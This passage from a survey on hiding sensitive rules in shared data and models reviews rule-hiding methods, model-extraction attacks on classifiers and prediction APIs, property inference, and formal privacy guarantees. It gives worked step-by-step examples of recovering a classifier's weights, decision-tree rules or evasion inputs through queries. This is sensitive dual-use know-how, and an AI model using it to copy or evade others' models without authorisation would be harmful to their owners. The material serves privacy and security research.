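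That makes these easy cases. Hiding a rule that rests on one record adds at most one or two errors, and changing two records out of 187, or eight out of 3,196, barely affects the competition between attributes at the higher nodes. The synthetic test of Swap-and-Add had shown that hiding prominent rules lowers accuracy more, and neither the heart-scan nor the chess tests tried LDH on such a rule. To hide a rule that covers several hundred customers, the strong mode would have to overwrite most attributes of all those customers and of everyone in the neighbouring branch.

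The diabetes experiments of 2021 are more systematic, since Feretzakis and colleagues hid each of the tree's eight lowest tests in turn instead of picking one. If the two classes are of roughly similar size, the original kappa of 0.9878 corresponds to about three errors in 520 records, and the worst result, 0.9756, to about six. They did not report how many records each hidden leaf held or which of the two merged classes was supposed to be secret. They also had to delete the patients' age, because LDH accepts only attributes with two values. Deleting age may well reduce a recipient's accuracy more than hiding any of the eight leaves, but they did not measure that.

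Only the test with CART used a second learning program. LDH had adjusted the data to hide the leaf from trees grown with the gain ratio, and the leaf vanished from the CART tree as well. Feretzakis and colleagues expect the same for any tree-growing program with an information-based splitting measure. This seems right for the strong mode, and should hold even for programs that don't grow trees, since no program can separate identical records. For the weak mode, a single test on a leaf with two records is little evidence. CART is also closely related to C4.5, whereas Verykios and colleagues had recommended testing sanitised data with an unfamiliar technique.

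The strong mode may also leave visible traces, because it sets the remaining attributes to "true" whether or not the combination makes sense. This could produce a group of people in the diabetes data who all report nearly every symptom, or positions in the chess data that can't occur on a board. A recipient who knows the method could look for such groups and tell from their shared values which branch the owner had altered. In the published heart-scan example, the owner avoids this by making the two patients match on more ordinary values, which departs from the algorithm as written.

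Later work mostly carried LDH into new fields. The group wrote a Java program that lets a user click on a test in the tree and receive the altered data, which it used for the diabetes experiments. *Knowledge Hiding in Decision Trees for Learning Analytics Applications* (2021) applies the approach to school and university records. The diabetes experiments were still restricted to two-valued attributes and two classes, a limit Kalles and colleagues had hoped to lift. The credit-card company would therefore have to turn salary and age into yes-or-no attributes, such as "earns more than 30,000", before using any of these methods. The thresholds it chose would determine which rules a recipient could find.

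## Attacks that recover rules and boundaries from a trained model, 2004 to 2026

A card company that does not trust these alterations could keep its records to itself and share only a classifier. Cryptographers had already worked out how several companies could train a classifier together without showing one another their records. But Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton (2004), in *When do data mining results violate privacy?*, pointed out that the classifier itself might reveal sensitive information.

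One test of whether a classifier violates privacy separates the attributes an attacker knows from the sensitive ones, then compares the attacker's error rate in guessing a sensitive attribute with and without the classifier. The classifier violates privacy if it lowers that error rate by more than a chosen amount. The comparison also depends on how many complete records the attacker already holds, because an attacker with plenty of records could train a classifier without help.

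In the example of the ten credit applications, an outsider might know who has a job and whom the company refused, and want to know who has defaulted before. Without the tree, the best guess is that nobody has, which is wrong for one applicant in ten. With the tree, the outsider can see that the company refuses employed applicants only for an earlier default, so the one employed applicant it refused must have defaulted. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to zero, even though the company built the tree to predict approvals, not defaults.

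The company can also keep the classifier private and only answer queries. How much this helps depends on how many queries an attacker needs to rebuild it.

### Finding a boundary from yes-or-no answers

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied spammers, who can send messages to a test account and see which ones get through. Their attacker starts with one example of each class and can ask about any input, but learns only the input's class. The target is a linear classifier, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

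Suppose the card company approves an applicant if salary minus twice the debt is above 12, with both in thousands. The home-loan company doesn't know this. It knows only that the card company approves a salary of 40 with a debt of 5, and refuses a salary of 20 with a debt of 10. It can find the boundary in four steps:

1. Start with the approved applicant and change one attribute at a time to the refused applicant's value. Lowering the salary to 20 leads to a refusal, so salary matters. Give it a weight of 1, since only the ratios between weights affect the answers.
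2. Keep the debt at 5 and repeatedly halve the interval between 20 and 40 to find the salary at which the answer changes, which is 22.
3. Lower the salary to 21. The applicant is now one unit short of the boundary.
4. Lower the debt until the answer changes, at 4.5. Half a unit of debt made up for one unit of salary, so debt has a weight of −2.

The boundary is therefore salary − 2 × debt = 12. Each further attribute takes one more search like the last step, and each extra query in a search doubles its precision. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can approximate every weight to within any chosen factor, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

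An attacker can't change a yes-or-no attribute by a small amount. Lowd and Meek prove that with such attributes, it is NP-hard even to determine whether a given attribute can ever affect the model's answer.

A classifier that consists of one rule is far easier to recover. Suppose the company refuses everyone who meets a certain combination of conditions and approves everyone else. The attacker takes a refused applicant and reverses one attribute at a time, restoring it before trying the next. The attributes whose reversal leads to approval are exactly the conditions of the rule. With 20 attributes, this takes 20 queries.

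A spammer needs only a message that gets through without too many changes, which doesn't require recovering the whole boundary. For linear filters with yes-or-no attributes, Lowd and Meek give an algorithm that finds such a message with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 English words, the median number of queries was 261,000 for the first filter and 119,000 for the second. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. At worst, the disguised message needed 50 per cent more changes than the best possible one. In 16 per cent of runs against the first filter and 28 per cent against the second, the attacker couldn't begin because it never found a word that changed the filter's answer.

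*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, 2010) extended this kind of attack to any classifier that divides the inputs into two sets, one of them convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Like the earlier attack, this one evades the classifier with close to the smallest change needed to the input, without reconstructing the boundary. These evasion attacks yield a single useful input and no rule, so they are less of a threat to an owner who only wants to keep a rule secret than to the owner of a spam filter.

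### Solving for the weights

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML trained classifiers for customers and let them query the classifiers online. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues noticed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that these services returned the class along with a confidence value to many decimal places, which makes some models extremely easy to copy.

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its total into a probability p. If x is the list of attribute values, w the list of weights and β a constant, then

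p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)), or ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Every answer is therefore a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d attributes has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough. An invented model with two attributes takes three:

| Salary | Debt | Probability of approval | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 | the constant is −2 |
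| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | salary has a weight of 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | −4 | debt has a weight of −2 |

Tramèr and colleagues copied a series of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same class as the originals on every test input. On Google's service the attack would have cost less than ten cents. The cost is the same whether the model was trained on a thousand records or a million.

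A neural network's equations are nonlinear, so the attacker has to solve them approximately. For networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, an average of 5,410 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. With ten times as many queries, the copies agreed on every tested input.

If the service stops returning confidence values, the attacker can use Lowd and Meek's boundary search. In the tests this took about 2,050 queries on average for a linear model, 50 times as many as equation solving. The attacker can also train a copy on the service's answers, query the service on the inputs the copy is least certain about, and retrain the copy. Retraining took 827 queries on average to reach 99 per cent agreement on linear models. For the small neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries gave 99.2 per cent agreement on test data and 98.2 per cent on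 random inputs. Retraining produces an approximate boundary, whereas equation solving recovers a logistic regression's weights almost exactly.

### Tracing the paths of a decision tree

An attacker can use a decision tree's confidence values even though the tree has no weights to solve for. Every record that reaches a given leaf gets the same class and the same confidence, so the pair can identify the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues find the conditions on each path by changing one attribute at a time and checking whether the leaf changes.

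Suppose an application form asks about employment, earlier default, and salary in whole thousands from 1 to 128. The company's tree has three leaves:

- If an earlier default, then refused (confidence 90 per cent).
- If no earlier default and a salary of at most 30, then refused (70 per cent).
- If no earlier default and a salary above 30, then approved (95 per cent).

The attacker starts with an employed applicant who has a salary of 50 and no earlier default, and gets the answer "approved, 95 per cent". Changing employment does not change the answer, so this path does not test employment. Changing earlier default gives "refused, 90 per cent", so the path tests earlier default, and the attacker has found a second leaf. The attacker then tries both ends of the salary range. The answer is the same at 128 but different at 1, so a threshold lies between them. Seven more queries (64, 32, 16,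 24, 28, 30 and 31) place it between 30 and 31. The attacker then repeats the procedure from an applicant in each new leaf.

| Starting applicant | Leaf | Conditions found | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| no default, salary 50 | approved, 95% | no default, salary above 30 | 12 |
| default, salary 50 | refused, 90% | default | 5 |
| no default, salary 30 | refused, 70% | no default, salary at most 30 | 12 |

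The algorithm also checks three applicants who turn out to belong to known leaves, for a total of 32 queries. Many of these repeat earlier ones, so an attacker who saves the answers needs to query only 17 of the 512 possible applicants. The attack recovers all three rules exactly and shows that employment does not affect the decision.

For a tree with m leaves, c categorical attributes with k values each, and n numeric attributes with r distinguishable values each, the number of queries grows no faster than

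m × (c × k + n × m × log₂ r)

For the example, the formula gives 3 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 7) = 75. This is well above the actual count because the formula allows for a tree that tests the same numeric attribute repeatedly.

The attack can fail when leaves return the same class and confidence. If both refusals in the example had a confidence of 90 per cent, the attacker would not notice the change from one leaf to the other. The attacker would then recover the third rule as "if a salary of at most 30, then refused", which predicts correctly for every applicant but isn't one of the tree's rules. In larger trees, a missed test can also hide entire branches.

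Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on trees that BigML's customers had made public. They also tried a version that uses incomplete queries. BigML accepted applications with blanks, and its trees stopped at the first test that needed a missing value and returned the prediction for that point. The attacker can therefore start with a blank application and work down from the root. The agreement figures in the table are for test data.

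| Tree | Leaves | Different names | Complete queries only | With incomplete queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 (100% agreement) | 29,609 (100%) |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 (92.5%) | 4,013 (100%) |
| Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.2%) | 21,808 (99.7%) |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |

They also ran the credit attack online, against a tree they had set up as a paid service on BigML. The attack took about ten minutes with incomplete queries, nearly all of it spent waiting for answers.

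Both versions depend on details that a service can withhold. Rounding the confidence to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, because more leaves then had the same confidence value and could not be told apart. Tramèr and colleagues did not attempt to copy a tree from class labels alone. The best earlier method they cite for that task handles only yes-or-no attributes, and the number of queries it needs can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

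### Trees from counterfactual explanations

A company that hides its confidence values may still have to explain its decisions. A common kind of explanation is the counterfactual, which gives an applicant the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome, such as "with a salary of 31,000 we would have approved you". In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use such explanations to copy decision trees exactly.

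The attacker queries the model at the middle of a region and receives the class of that point, along with the nearest input in the region that has a different class. The attacker then divides the region where the attributes of the two inputs differ and repeats the procedure in each part. If a region contains no input with a different class, all of it belongs to one class and the attacker stops dividing it.

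On the three-leaf tree this works as follows, with distances measured as a share of each attribute's range:

1. Ask about a salary of 64 with no default. The answer is "approved", and the nearest refusal is a salary of 30. Divide the applicants at 30.
2. Ask about the middle of the lower part. The answer is "refused", with no counterfactual, so everyone with a salary of up to 30 is refused.
3. Ask about the middle of the upper part, again with no default. The answer is "approved", and the nearest refusal has an earlier default. Divide by earlier default.
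4. Ask about each of the two remaining parts. Neither has a counterfactual.

Five queries are enough, compared with 17 for path tracing, and the attacker doesn't need confidence values. The copy gives the same answer as the company's model for all 512 applicants, but its rules differ. The original rule "if an earlier default, then refused" applies at any salary, whereas the copy has one rule that refuses everyone with a salary of up to 30 and another that refuses higher earners with an earlier default. Khouna and colleagues call such a copy functionally equivalent. It reproduces the boundary exactly, so the attacker can use it to check any suspected rule without querying the company again.

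The number of queries can grow quickly when thresholds on different attributes cross. With ten thresholds on each of three attributes, the attack may take up to 2,661 queries, while someone who already knew the tree might need only 61 to confirm it. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that divides regions in this way has a better worst case.

In practice, the attack did much better than that against random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants.

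| Trees in the forest | Total nodes | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 | 100% |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 | 100% |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 | 100% |

These results count against Tramèr and colleagues' suspicion that combining many trees would make a model harder to copy, since many of the nodes are redundant and the whole forest reduces to a fairly small tree. But the COMPAS data has only five attributes, three of them binary, which limits how complicated the boundary can be. For single trees on other data sets, the attack usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path tracing, though the gap was smaller for large trees on the two data sets with the most attributes.

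The attack requires each explanation to be the nearest possible one, and the attacker must be able to restrict the search to a chosen region. A lender that explains only its refusals, or suggests a practical change that may not be the smallest, doesn't meet these requirements. Other attacks train a copy of the model on the explanations. They often did better with explanations that were not the nearest, probably because these were more varied. On the COMPAS forests, such attacks reached 98 to 100 per cent agreement after 3,000 queries, but they can't prove that a copy is exact.

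### Neural networks from class labels alone

Recovering a neural network's parameters from class labels was long infeasible in practice. Cryptographers took up the problem because a network, like a cipher, alternates linear and nonlinear steps that depend on secret numbers. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues published a method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, but they tested parts of it with access to the network's internal values. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels.

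The attack works on networks of ReLU neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. The boundary can bend where a neuron switches, and these bends reveal the weights.

1. The attacker finds points on the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels.
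2. It follows the boundary to a bend and measures the direction at right angles to the flat piece on each side.
3. It works out which bends come from the same neuron. In the first layer, one bend narrows the neuron's weights down to a plane, and a second bend from the same neuron usually narrows them down to a line.
4. It works out on which side of the bend the neuron is on. Until then, it knows the weights only up to their sign. (Their overall size doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it.)
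5. It uses the recovered layer to attack the next one.

The fourth step was the main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues' method walks along the boundary in both directions and relies on the fact that active neurons tend to affect later layers sooner. It needs 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron and many new queries. Ito and colleagues instead compare the neuron's weights with the two directions the attacker has already measured. The similarity varies more on the side where the neuron is on, so about 50 bends are enough to tell the sides apart, usually without any new queries. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in layers two to five, but the researchers supplied exact values for everything else.

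The complete attack succeeded on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs, but these were random noise, so the test doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes. For the six-layer networks, the attacker first had to collect 400,000 bends.

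Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the third step. Their method sorted 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. They also give query counts, all for networks that return only a label. For the first three rows of the table, they recovered the weights but not their signs.

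| Part of the network | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, 64 neurons | 21 million | 0.05 |
| Second layer, 64 neurons | 1.8 billion | 4.2 |
| Third layer, 26 of 64 neurons | 4.9 billion | 6.6 |
| Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier | 2.1 billion | 12.7 |

The attack recovered the LeNet-5 weights almost perfectly, with a largest error of about 10⁻¹¹. But it needed 2.1 billion queries, and finishing in 12.7 hours required about 46,000 answers a second. At Google's minimum 2016 price of fifty cents per thousand queries, the attack would cost about a million dollars. At the tenth of a second per answer that Tramèr and colleagues measured at Amazon, sending the queries one after another would take more than six years. An online service could easily notice or block such an attack, but a company that sells a device containing the network has no such protection.

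Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any numbers as input, and attacks a network that calculates with high precision. Two other papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, address attackers who do not know the network's structure.

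For a rival who only wants the predictions, retraining a copy takes far less effort than recovering the weights. Neither approach produces a readable rule, but an attacker with a good copy can make up any number of applicants, have the copy classify them, and grow a decision tree from the results. Craven and Shavlik used a similar technique in 1996 to make neural networks easier to understand. The tree's rules are approximate because it only imitates the network, but the attacker can grow more trees without sending the company another query.

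### Learning a fact about the training data

An attacker who uses property inference mainly wants to learn about the data used to train a model. Extraction sometimes reveals such facts by accident. Amazon's service divided each numeric attribute into ranges that held equal numbers of training records, and Tramèr and colleagues had to find the limits of those ranges before they could copy a model. With ten salary ranges, for instance, the lowest limit would be the salary below which a tenth of the company's applicants fall.

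*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Mancini and colleagues, 2015) sets out a general method. Suppose the home-loan company wants to know whether half or only a fifth of the card company's applicants had defaulted before.

1. It puts together many training sets of its own, half of them with 50 per cent defaulters and half with 20 per cent.
2. It trains a classifier of the card company's type on each set.
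3. It turns the internal numbers of each classifier into a record, and labels that record "50 per cent" or "20 per cent".
4. It trains another classifier on these records and applies it to the card company's model.

Ateniese and colleagues used this method to tell whether a speech recogniser's training data included speakers with an Indian accent, and whether a network-traffic classifier had learned from Google traffic. The attacker needs data similar to the owner's and the model's internal numbers, which it could get by extraction. Neural networks are harder to attack this way because reordering the neurons within a layer changes the list of numbers but not the predictions. Ganju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by representing each layer in a way that does not depend on the order of its neurons.

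Attack accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, so *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2022) converts it into the number of records, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, that would let the attacker guess equally well. For example, an attack might guess correctly 77 per cent of the time whether 50 or 20 per cent of the records in that source belong to defaulters. One record would allow a correct guess 65 per cent of the time and five would allow it 77 per cent of the time, so the attack reveals about as much as five records. Suri and Evans also found that attacks that needed little computation often worked as well as training a classifier on other classifiers.

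The risk is greater if the attacker can contribute to the training data. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2022), Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase had the attacker supply specially chosen records and then query the finished model, without access to its parameters. When the attacker supplied 9 to 10 per cent of the data, it chose correctly between two possible proportions more than 90 per cent of the time in all their experiments. Chaudhari and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack, SNAP, had a 34 per cent higher success rate on census data and was 56.5 times as fast. SNAP can also estimate the proportion itself. Two lenders that pool their records to train a joint model would give each other this kind of access.

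Property inference can also reveal a hidden rule, because a rule's confidence is a proportion in the training data. To test the rule "if employed and an earlier default, then refused", the home-loan company could build half its training sets so that the rule holds for 90 per cent of such applicants and the other half so that it holds for 50 per cent. The attack can only confirm or reject a rule that the attacker already suspects, and it works less well for rules that cover few records, because those records have little influence on the model.

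## What formal privacy guarantees do and do not hide, 2006 to 2026

Most methods for hiding rules come with no proof that they will withstand attacks their designers did not foresee. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, has such a proof, and nothing a recipient later computes from the result can weaken its guarantee. However, the guarantee covers individual records and does not extend to the rules that can be learned from them.

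An algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often zero. With ε at 1 and δ at 0, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with an applicant's record as without it. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that the applicant is in the data can end up at most 73 per cent sure.

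To publish a count, an owner can use the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise z with the density

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b)

The scale b is also the average size of the noise. One record changes a count by at most 1, so a scale of 1/ε is enough. Shifting the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε.

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, use a study of smoking and cancer to explain what differential privacy does not protect. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker would have paid more even without taking part, because the harm comes from the study's conclusion and not from the smoker's own record. Differential privacy is designed to allow this, since medical research is done to reach such conclusions. The card company, however, wants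 to hide the conclusion itself.

### Nine records and a little noise

To hide a leaf of nine positive records, Feretzakis and colleagues had to add 1,000 invented records to a table of 1,000. Suppose the owner instead publishes the tree with a noisy count of each class at every leaf. This example leaves aside how the owner chooses the tests. With ε at 1, the noise has a scale of 1 and pushes the count of nine below zero with a probability of ½ × e⁻⁹, or about 0.00006. A recipient who labels the leaf with whichever class has the higher noisy count gets it wrong about three times in 10,000, so anyone can still read the rule from the published tree.

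The guarantee does extend to groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows. Under this property, called group privacy, a guarantee that holds with ε for one record holds with kε for k records. For nine records at ε = 1, the factor of 2.72 becomes e⁹, or about 8,100. To keep the factor at 2.72 for all nine together, the owner needs noise with a scale of 9.

The table below shows how this affects the sensitive leaf and a harmless leaf of 100 negative records in the same tree. The third column is for an attacker who initially thinks the sensitive leaf is equally likely to hold nine positives or none.

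| Noise scale | ε for the nine together | Attacker's highest possible certainty | Sensitive leaf gets the wrong label | Harmless leaf gets the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99.99% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 9 | 1 | 73% | 28% | 0.005% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48% | 26% |

Noise with a scale of 9 does little harm to the larger leaf, but the recipient still labels the sensitive leaf correctly 72 per cent of the time. A scale of 90 hides the nine records well but ruins the harmless rule about a quarter of the time. If the sensitive rule covered 300 records, even the weaker of these protections would require noise with a scale of 300 at every leaf, in a table of only 1,000 records.

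### How accurate private decision trees are

A tree-growing program also has to choose its tests, and each look at the data uses up part of the total ε, called the privacy budget. An early private version of ID3, by Blum and colleagues, used noisy counts to compute each attribute's information gain separately. As *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2025) explains, this wastes the budget, and Friedman and Schuster improved on it in 2010 by using the exponential mechanism to compare all the attributes in one query. This mechanism picks an attribute with score u with probability proportional to e^(εu / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one record can change a score.

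If a split's score is the number of records it would classify correctly, employment scores 8 and earlier default scores 7 in the ten credit applications. Adding or removing one record changes each score by at most 1, so with ε at 1 the program picks employment only 62 per cent of the time. If every count were ten times as large, it would pick employment 99.3 per cent of the time. Private trees are therefore poor on small tables and much better on large ones, where they learn the same general patterns as ordinary trees.

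The privacy budget has to cover both the tests and the leaves of a tree, and in a forest it has to cover every tree. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the common approach of giving each of T trees a budget of ε/T. Many designers chose the tests at random and used the data only to label the leaves, so the tests used none of the budget. But random tests often miss the structure of the data, and the forest may then predict the most common class for everyone.

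Lebeda, Erb and colleagues (2026) judged in *Lumberjack* that earlier private forests typically lost too much accuracy to be practical. They also found privacy flaws in more than ten papers, including every one they reviewed whose private forest chose its tests from the data. The accuracy reported in those papers therefore came with weaker protection than claimed.

Lumberjack, a method by Lebeda and colleagues, grows very deep trees with random tests, then spends most of its privacy budget on finding which nodes hold enough records to be worth dividing. It prunes the rest and adds noise to the choice of class at each leaf. Lebeda and colleagues tested it on five prediction tasks from US census data, with between 48,842 and 378,817 records and ε between 0.5 and 8. It beat every other private forest on all five tasks. It also often beat an ordinary decision tree with no privacy protection,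 even at moderate privacy levels, but it was less accurate than an unprotected forest.

That helps anyone who wants to predict incomes, but it makes the rules behind those predictions harder to hide. A recipient can still train a readable decision tree on the private forest's predictions, as with any copied model. Doing so does not violate the privacy guarantee, which never covered the rules.

Very small rules may disappear by accident. For a single tree, Lumberjack's threshold for splitting a node is 58 records when ε is 1 and 494 when ε is 0.1. A rule that requires splitting a group of nine records will almost never appear. A leaf of nine can still appear if its parent node is large enough, and broad rules pass the threshold easily.

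Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, regard a program called S-BDT as the state of the art for boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They consider its balance of accuracy and privacy good even when ε is 0.1 or less. It too picks its tests at random. They also show that the guarantee covers only the published model. By timing S-BDT as it trained on tiny data sets, they detected an extra record in 29 per cent of the cases where it was present, with false alarms in 0.2 per cent of the others. With ε at 0.1 and the same rate of false alarms, the published model alone would allow a detection rate of only about 0.22 per cent. Their hardened version limits this leak and decides when to stop adding trees without further loss of privacy. It is less accurate than S-BDT with the best settings, but an owner can't find those settings without leaking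 information.

### Naming the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, give the owner a way to define privacy for other kinds of secret, including facts about a whole table. The owner, or an expert in the field, specifies three things:

1. A list of potential secrets, such as "the rule about employed applicants with an earlier default has a confidence of 90 per cent".
2. Pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as a confidence of 90 per cent and one of 50 per cent.
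3. A set of probability distributions, each of which represents one attacker's beliefs about how the data arose.

The algorithm M satisfies the definition if, for every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every set of beliefs θ and every result ω,

P(M(Data) = ω | sᵢ, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Data) = ω | sⱼ, θ)

and the same holds with the two secrets exchanged. The probabilities cover the data as well as the noise, since the attacker is uncertain about both. If an attacker thinks 90 per cent is twice as likely as 50 per cent and ε is 0.1, then after seeing the result the attacker will think it at most 2.21 times as likely.

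Because the owner chooses the pairs, the definition can allow an attacker to learn harmless facts. In one of Kifer and Machanavajjhala's examples, an attacker is allowed to learn that Bob is ill but not whether he has cancer or AIDS. The weakness is in the third item, because if the owner leaves out a realistic set of beliefs, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who holds them.

Pufferfish is a definition, so the accuracy lost depends on the mechanism used to satisfy it. Song and colleagues (2017) introduced the first general one, the Wasserstein mechanism. The owner works out how the published figure would be distributed under each of two secrets, then finds the way to turn one distribution into the other that minimizes the longest distance any probability is moved. The scale of the noise is that distance, in the worst case over all pairs of secrets and all beliefs, divided by ε.

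*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) works through a case with four people and two yes-or-no attributes. Suppose the attributes are approval and earlier default, and a company wants to publish how many of the four people it approved but hide how many had defaulted. The amount of noise it must add depends on what it assumes about the approval rates of defaulters and non-defaulters.

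| Both approval rates lie between | Longest move | Noise scale at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% and 70% | 2 | 2 |
| 0% and 100% | 4 | 4 |

The last row shows the result with no assumptions, where the noise is as large as group privacy would require for all four people. That much noise makes a published count useless when it can only run from 0 to 4. The calculation can also be very slow, because the number of pairs of secrets may grow exponentially.

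### Attribute privacy

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for faster mechanisms to protect two kinds of secret. Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the records the owner holds, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a certain disease. Distributional attribute privacy protects a fact about the population the records come from.

For the first kind, they assume that the records are independent and that the published figure follows a normal distribution with the same variance whatever the secret is. The owner then adds normally distributed noise with the variance

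σ² = (cΔ / ε)² − Var, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Δ is the most the secret can change the figure's expected value, and Var is how much the figure still varies once the secret is fixed. If the figure varies enough by itself, the owner can publish it without adding noise.

In their example, a school publishes the average weight of its students and hides their average test score and family income. The natural variation of an average shrinks as the number of students grows, while Δ stays the same. In a large school, natural variation therefore does almost nothing to hide the private averages, and collecting more records does not reduce the added noise. Under ordinary differential privacy, more records would reduce the noise because each student would have less effect on the average.

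To hide facts about the population, the owner must know how the attributes depend on one another and draw these dependencies as a network. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the school now wants to hide the distribution of family income. Their network links income and test scores to height and weight only through gender. If income and gender are only weakly linked, the school can publish the number of tall students without adding noise.

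But to publish the number of tall students with high test scores, it has to add noise. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows for a change in every student's score, which could move the count from all the students to none. The noise scale is then at least the number of students divided by ε, which makes the count useless at any ordinary level of privacy. They prove these guarantees but report no tests on real data, so they give no measured loss of accuracy.

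### Distribution privacy

Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, did measure the loss. They took a definition by Kawamoto and Murakami from 2019 and applied it to whole tables. The owner lists pairs of distributions that might have produced the table, and the published result must be almost equally likely under both members of a pair:

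Pr[M(Data) ∈ S | θᵢ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) ∈ S | θⱼ] + δ

The owner only has to model the data for each value of the secret, not how every attribute depends on every other.

Their main method, the Expected Value Mechanism, assumes that a change in the secret shifts the distribution of the published figures without altering its shape. The noise is proportional to the largest shift. A refinement assumes the shifts all go in one direction. For instance, if a rise in the share of female customers always raises two published averages in the same proportion, the owner needs to add noise only along that direction. The refinement also counts natural variation in the data toward the noise required.

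The test used groups of 100 people from the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census. The published figures were the averages for age, years of education and weekly working hours, and the numbers of women and never-married people. The secret was whether 45 or 55 per cent of the group earned over $50,000. The error in the table is the straight-line distance between the five true figures and the five published ones.

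| Method | Error at ε = 0.2 | Error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Value Mechanism | 177 | 35 |
| The same, with noise in one direction and credit for natural variation | 70 | 13 |
| Group privacy for all 100 people | 7,395 | 1,540 |

The new methods are far better than group privacy, which performs poorly. Chen and Ohrimenko also ran a property inference attack, which guessed the secret correctly 75 per cent of the time from the unprotected figures. Their mechanisms reduced this to nearly 50 per cent with ε at 0.1. The error is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so the basic method's error at that setting would be about 350. Each of the five figures lies between 0 and 100, so no two groups can be more than about 224 apart, and the published figures give almost no information about the group.

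The refined method does better. Its error would be around 140, but all of it lies along one line, so a recipient can still recover combinations of the figures that the noise doesn't affect. Chen and Ohrimenko found that it added less noise than ordinary differential privacy when the two possible shares of high earners were no more than 12 percentage points apart. Hiding whether a rule's confidence is 90 or 50 per cent means covering a gap of 40 points, which would take about four times the noise of the 10-point test if the published figures respond in the same way.

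They also prove how much the guarantee weakens when the owner's model is slightly wrong. If the true probabilities differ from the assumed ones by a factor of at most e^λ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2λ. This helps with small errors, but the owner still needs some evidence of how small they are.

Repeated releases also cause difficulty. With differential privacy, the values of ε add up, but Pufferfish guarantees combine only under certain conditions, which *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) was still studying. Suppose the number of applicants with a mortgage varies widely, and no applicant with a mortgage has ever defaulted. The company could publish the number who have either a mortgage or an earlier default, because the variation in mortgages hides the number of defaults. The number with a mortgage also seems safe to publish on its own, but anyone who has both figures can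 subtract one from the other to find how many applicants have defaulted.

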